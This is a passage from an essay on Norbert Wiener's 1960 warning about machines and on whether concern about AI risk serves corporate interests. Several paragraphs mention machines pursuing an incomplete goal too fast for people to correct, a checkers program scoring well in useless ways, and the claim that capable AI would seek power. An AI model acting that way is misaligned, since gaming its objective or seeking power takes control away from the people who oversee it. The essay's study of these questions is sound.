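Wiener's motives reveal very little about those of present-day donors. He took no money from people who stood to gain from his warning, but that doesn't show whether Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic and also paid for research on AI's dangers, preferred remedies that suited the company. Only financial records and the donors' own decisions can show that, so Wiener's example doesn't answer the charge of self-interest.

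Wiener's example does refute the claim that warnings like his always serve the industry. In 1960 IBM's experts told the newspapers there was nothing to fear. Wiener had already turned down General Electric and avoided the military funding that was building up his own field.

Wiener also fits badly with a subtler explanation from a writer for Cybernetic Forests, who rejected the idea that AI engineers talk about extinction out of pure cynicism. The writer argued that the engineers have compromised in order to build something, and that believing their work will decide humanity's fate makes the compromises easier to live with. Wiener stopped working on computers and warned about them anyway. Yet he felt some unease himself, writing in *Cybernetics* that the founders of the new science were in a moral position that was "to say the least, not very comfortable". The explanation may still be right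 about engineers who warn about AI and go on building it.

Srinivasan thinks philosophers are too quick to dismiss criticism of an idea's function. Her example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argued that talk of human rights helped powerful countries maintain their dominance while they claimed to serve justice. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for failing to transform the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn was explaining why people took up this way of talking so widely, not blaming the ideal.

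Wiener published his warning in a leading journal in 1960. The largest computer company contradicted it at the time, and it had little effect on policy. In the 2020s the heads of the largest AI companies gave a similar warning, and governments listened. A critic could suggest that the warning succeeded because it had become useful to powerful companies. But the machines had also improved enormously, which would explain the attention just as well. Both changes happened at about the same time, so comparing 1960 with the present cannot separate their effects.

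Queloz adds that the original function of a practice shows what it does today only if the conditions that gave it this function still exist. He discusses a theory that morality arose in groups of 50 to 150 people, who behaved well partly because they expected to meet again. In a large modern society, where strangers may never meet again, that theory doesn't show what morality is for. Wiener's warning embarrassed companies that denied the danger, but this doesn't prove that the same warning embarrasses companies that admit it. The same rule applies to critics, who can't use what the Extropians hoped for on a mailing list in the 1990s to show what a safety test does for a company now.

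The critics' description of present effects is more convincing, and Wiener's example does not weaken it. The writer for Cybernetic Forests argued that talk of alignment draws regulators' attention away from systems already in use, and that it often implies only a few trusted companies can develop AI safely. When Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, asked how regulating less would help "with the killing thing", the writer answered that what governments regulate matters more than how much.

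AI companies could even use part of his reasoning in their own defense. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, because "they belong to the age", and could only hand them over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". People who build powerful AI often similarly argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. But believing that a technology can't be suppressed doesn't require anyone to help build it. Wiener concluded instead that scientists should make the public understand what was coming and keep their own work as far as possible from war and exploitation.

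### What Wiener's warning assumes

The charge of content depends on what the argument assumes. Wiener's 1960 argument assumes only a machine that pursues an incomplete measure of success too quickly for people to correct it. It requires no view about markets, and although the bottle factory's owner is a capitalist, he is the victim. It doesn't require a utopia either, since it would hold for someone who expected nothing good from machines. It also doesn't depend on future populations. Wiener wanted the human race to survive, but he considered overpopulation the most serious danger it faced, so he is unlikely to have accepted Bostrom's calculation about future lives.

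The charge fails against the basic argument about loss of control, but it holds against people who use Bostrom's calculation to put extinction ahead of almost every present injustice. Wiener's reasoning also doesn't support the whole modern argument, because he did not defend the claim that a capable machine would seek power for itself.

A critic can find one political assumption in the word "we" in Wiener's article. Wiener wanted the machine to have "the purpose which we really desire", as if everybody desired the same thing. In the bottle factory, the owner wants profit and the workers want to keep their jobs. A machine that understood the owner perfectly might dismiss all the workers. The passage on slavery has a similar fault. Wiener granted that slavery is cruel but then discussed why it is inconvenient for the master, so the reader sees a dangerous machine only from its owner's point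 of view. Elsewhere, however, he constantly asked whose purposes machines would serve.

By 1960, Wiener had a better model for disobedient machines than the businessmen he disliked. It was a checkers program whose designer had to stop it from scoring well in useless ways. This counts against a criticism one could draw from Chiang's comparison of superintelligent AI to a corporation. Because Wiener attacked the market in 1948 and warned about disobedient machines in 1949, one could argue that he too imagined the machine in the image of those businessmen.

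The comparison mostly restates what Wiener had already written about organizations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". Two years before Chiang, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis wrote in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) that people had long been building "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" such as governments and corporations. In a talk published on John Brockman's website Edge, he called corporations and nation states early intelligences whose goals are not necessarily well aligned with those of the people who create, own or sustain them.

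Hillis used the comparison while predicting that thinking machines would be "hungry for power", whereas Chiang used it to explain away the fear of such machines. The comparison better supports the fear. If people have already built powerful organizations that pursue goals their members don't share, and have found them hard to correct, they might well do the same with machines. People can fear both corporations and machines, as Wiener did.

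### The warning without the politics

The critics' best reply is that AI safety kept Wiener's technical warning and dropped his politics. No critic seems to have made this case in full. Cybernetic Forests came closest, contrasting Wiener's ideas about feedback with current talk of extinction. Adamson complains that researchers pay little attention to Wiener's criticism of military funding and "megabuck" science, but he was not writing specifically about AI safety.

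The reply is strong because Wiener's politics had practical uses. He wanted to keep a human critic in charge of the machine, and somebody has to insist on that when it costs money. Adamson argues that profit-seeking organizations can be expected to remove people from a process and leave the problems for later if that is immediately profitable. He concludes that the labor movement's interest in its own survival coincides with humanity's interest in staying responsible for its future. On this view, the dockworkers who kept fully automated terminals out of their ports were helping to preserve human control as well as their wages. Researchers who read only Wiener's sentence about purpose learn what could go wrong, but not who might have both the power and a reason to prevent it.

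But if the founders, Good and Yudkowsky, did not get their worry about AI from Wiener, they did not "drop" his politics. The reply applies better to the later academics who do quote him, and to anyone who uses his name to make the field look independent of business.

The defenders' best answer is that Wiener left his politics out of the article they quote. It discusses nuclear war, but not the unions, the profit motive or his refusal to work for the military. He was writing for scientists of every political opinion, and they could accept his argument without agreeing with him about the market. There is still good reason to leave politics out, since Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon could sign the same statement against superintelligence only because signing it did not require them to agree about capitalism. People who accept the technical argument can still add their own politics, as Alex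 Turner did when he fought Google's contract with the Pentagon.

Wiener's example answers the charge that the ideas behind AI risk concern are pro-capitalist and techno-utopian, but not the charge that the concern serves corporate interests in practice. If people of any politics can accept a warning, any company can quote it, including companies that Wiener would have refused to work for.
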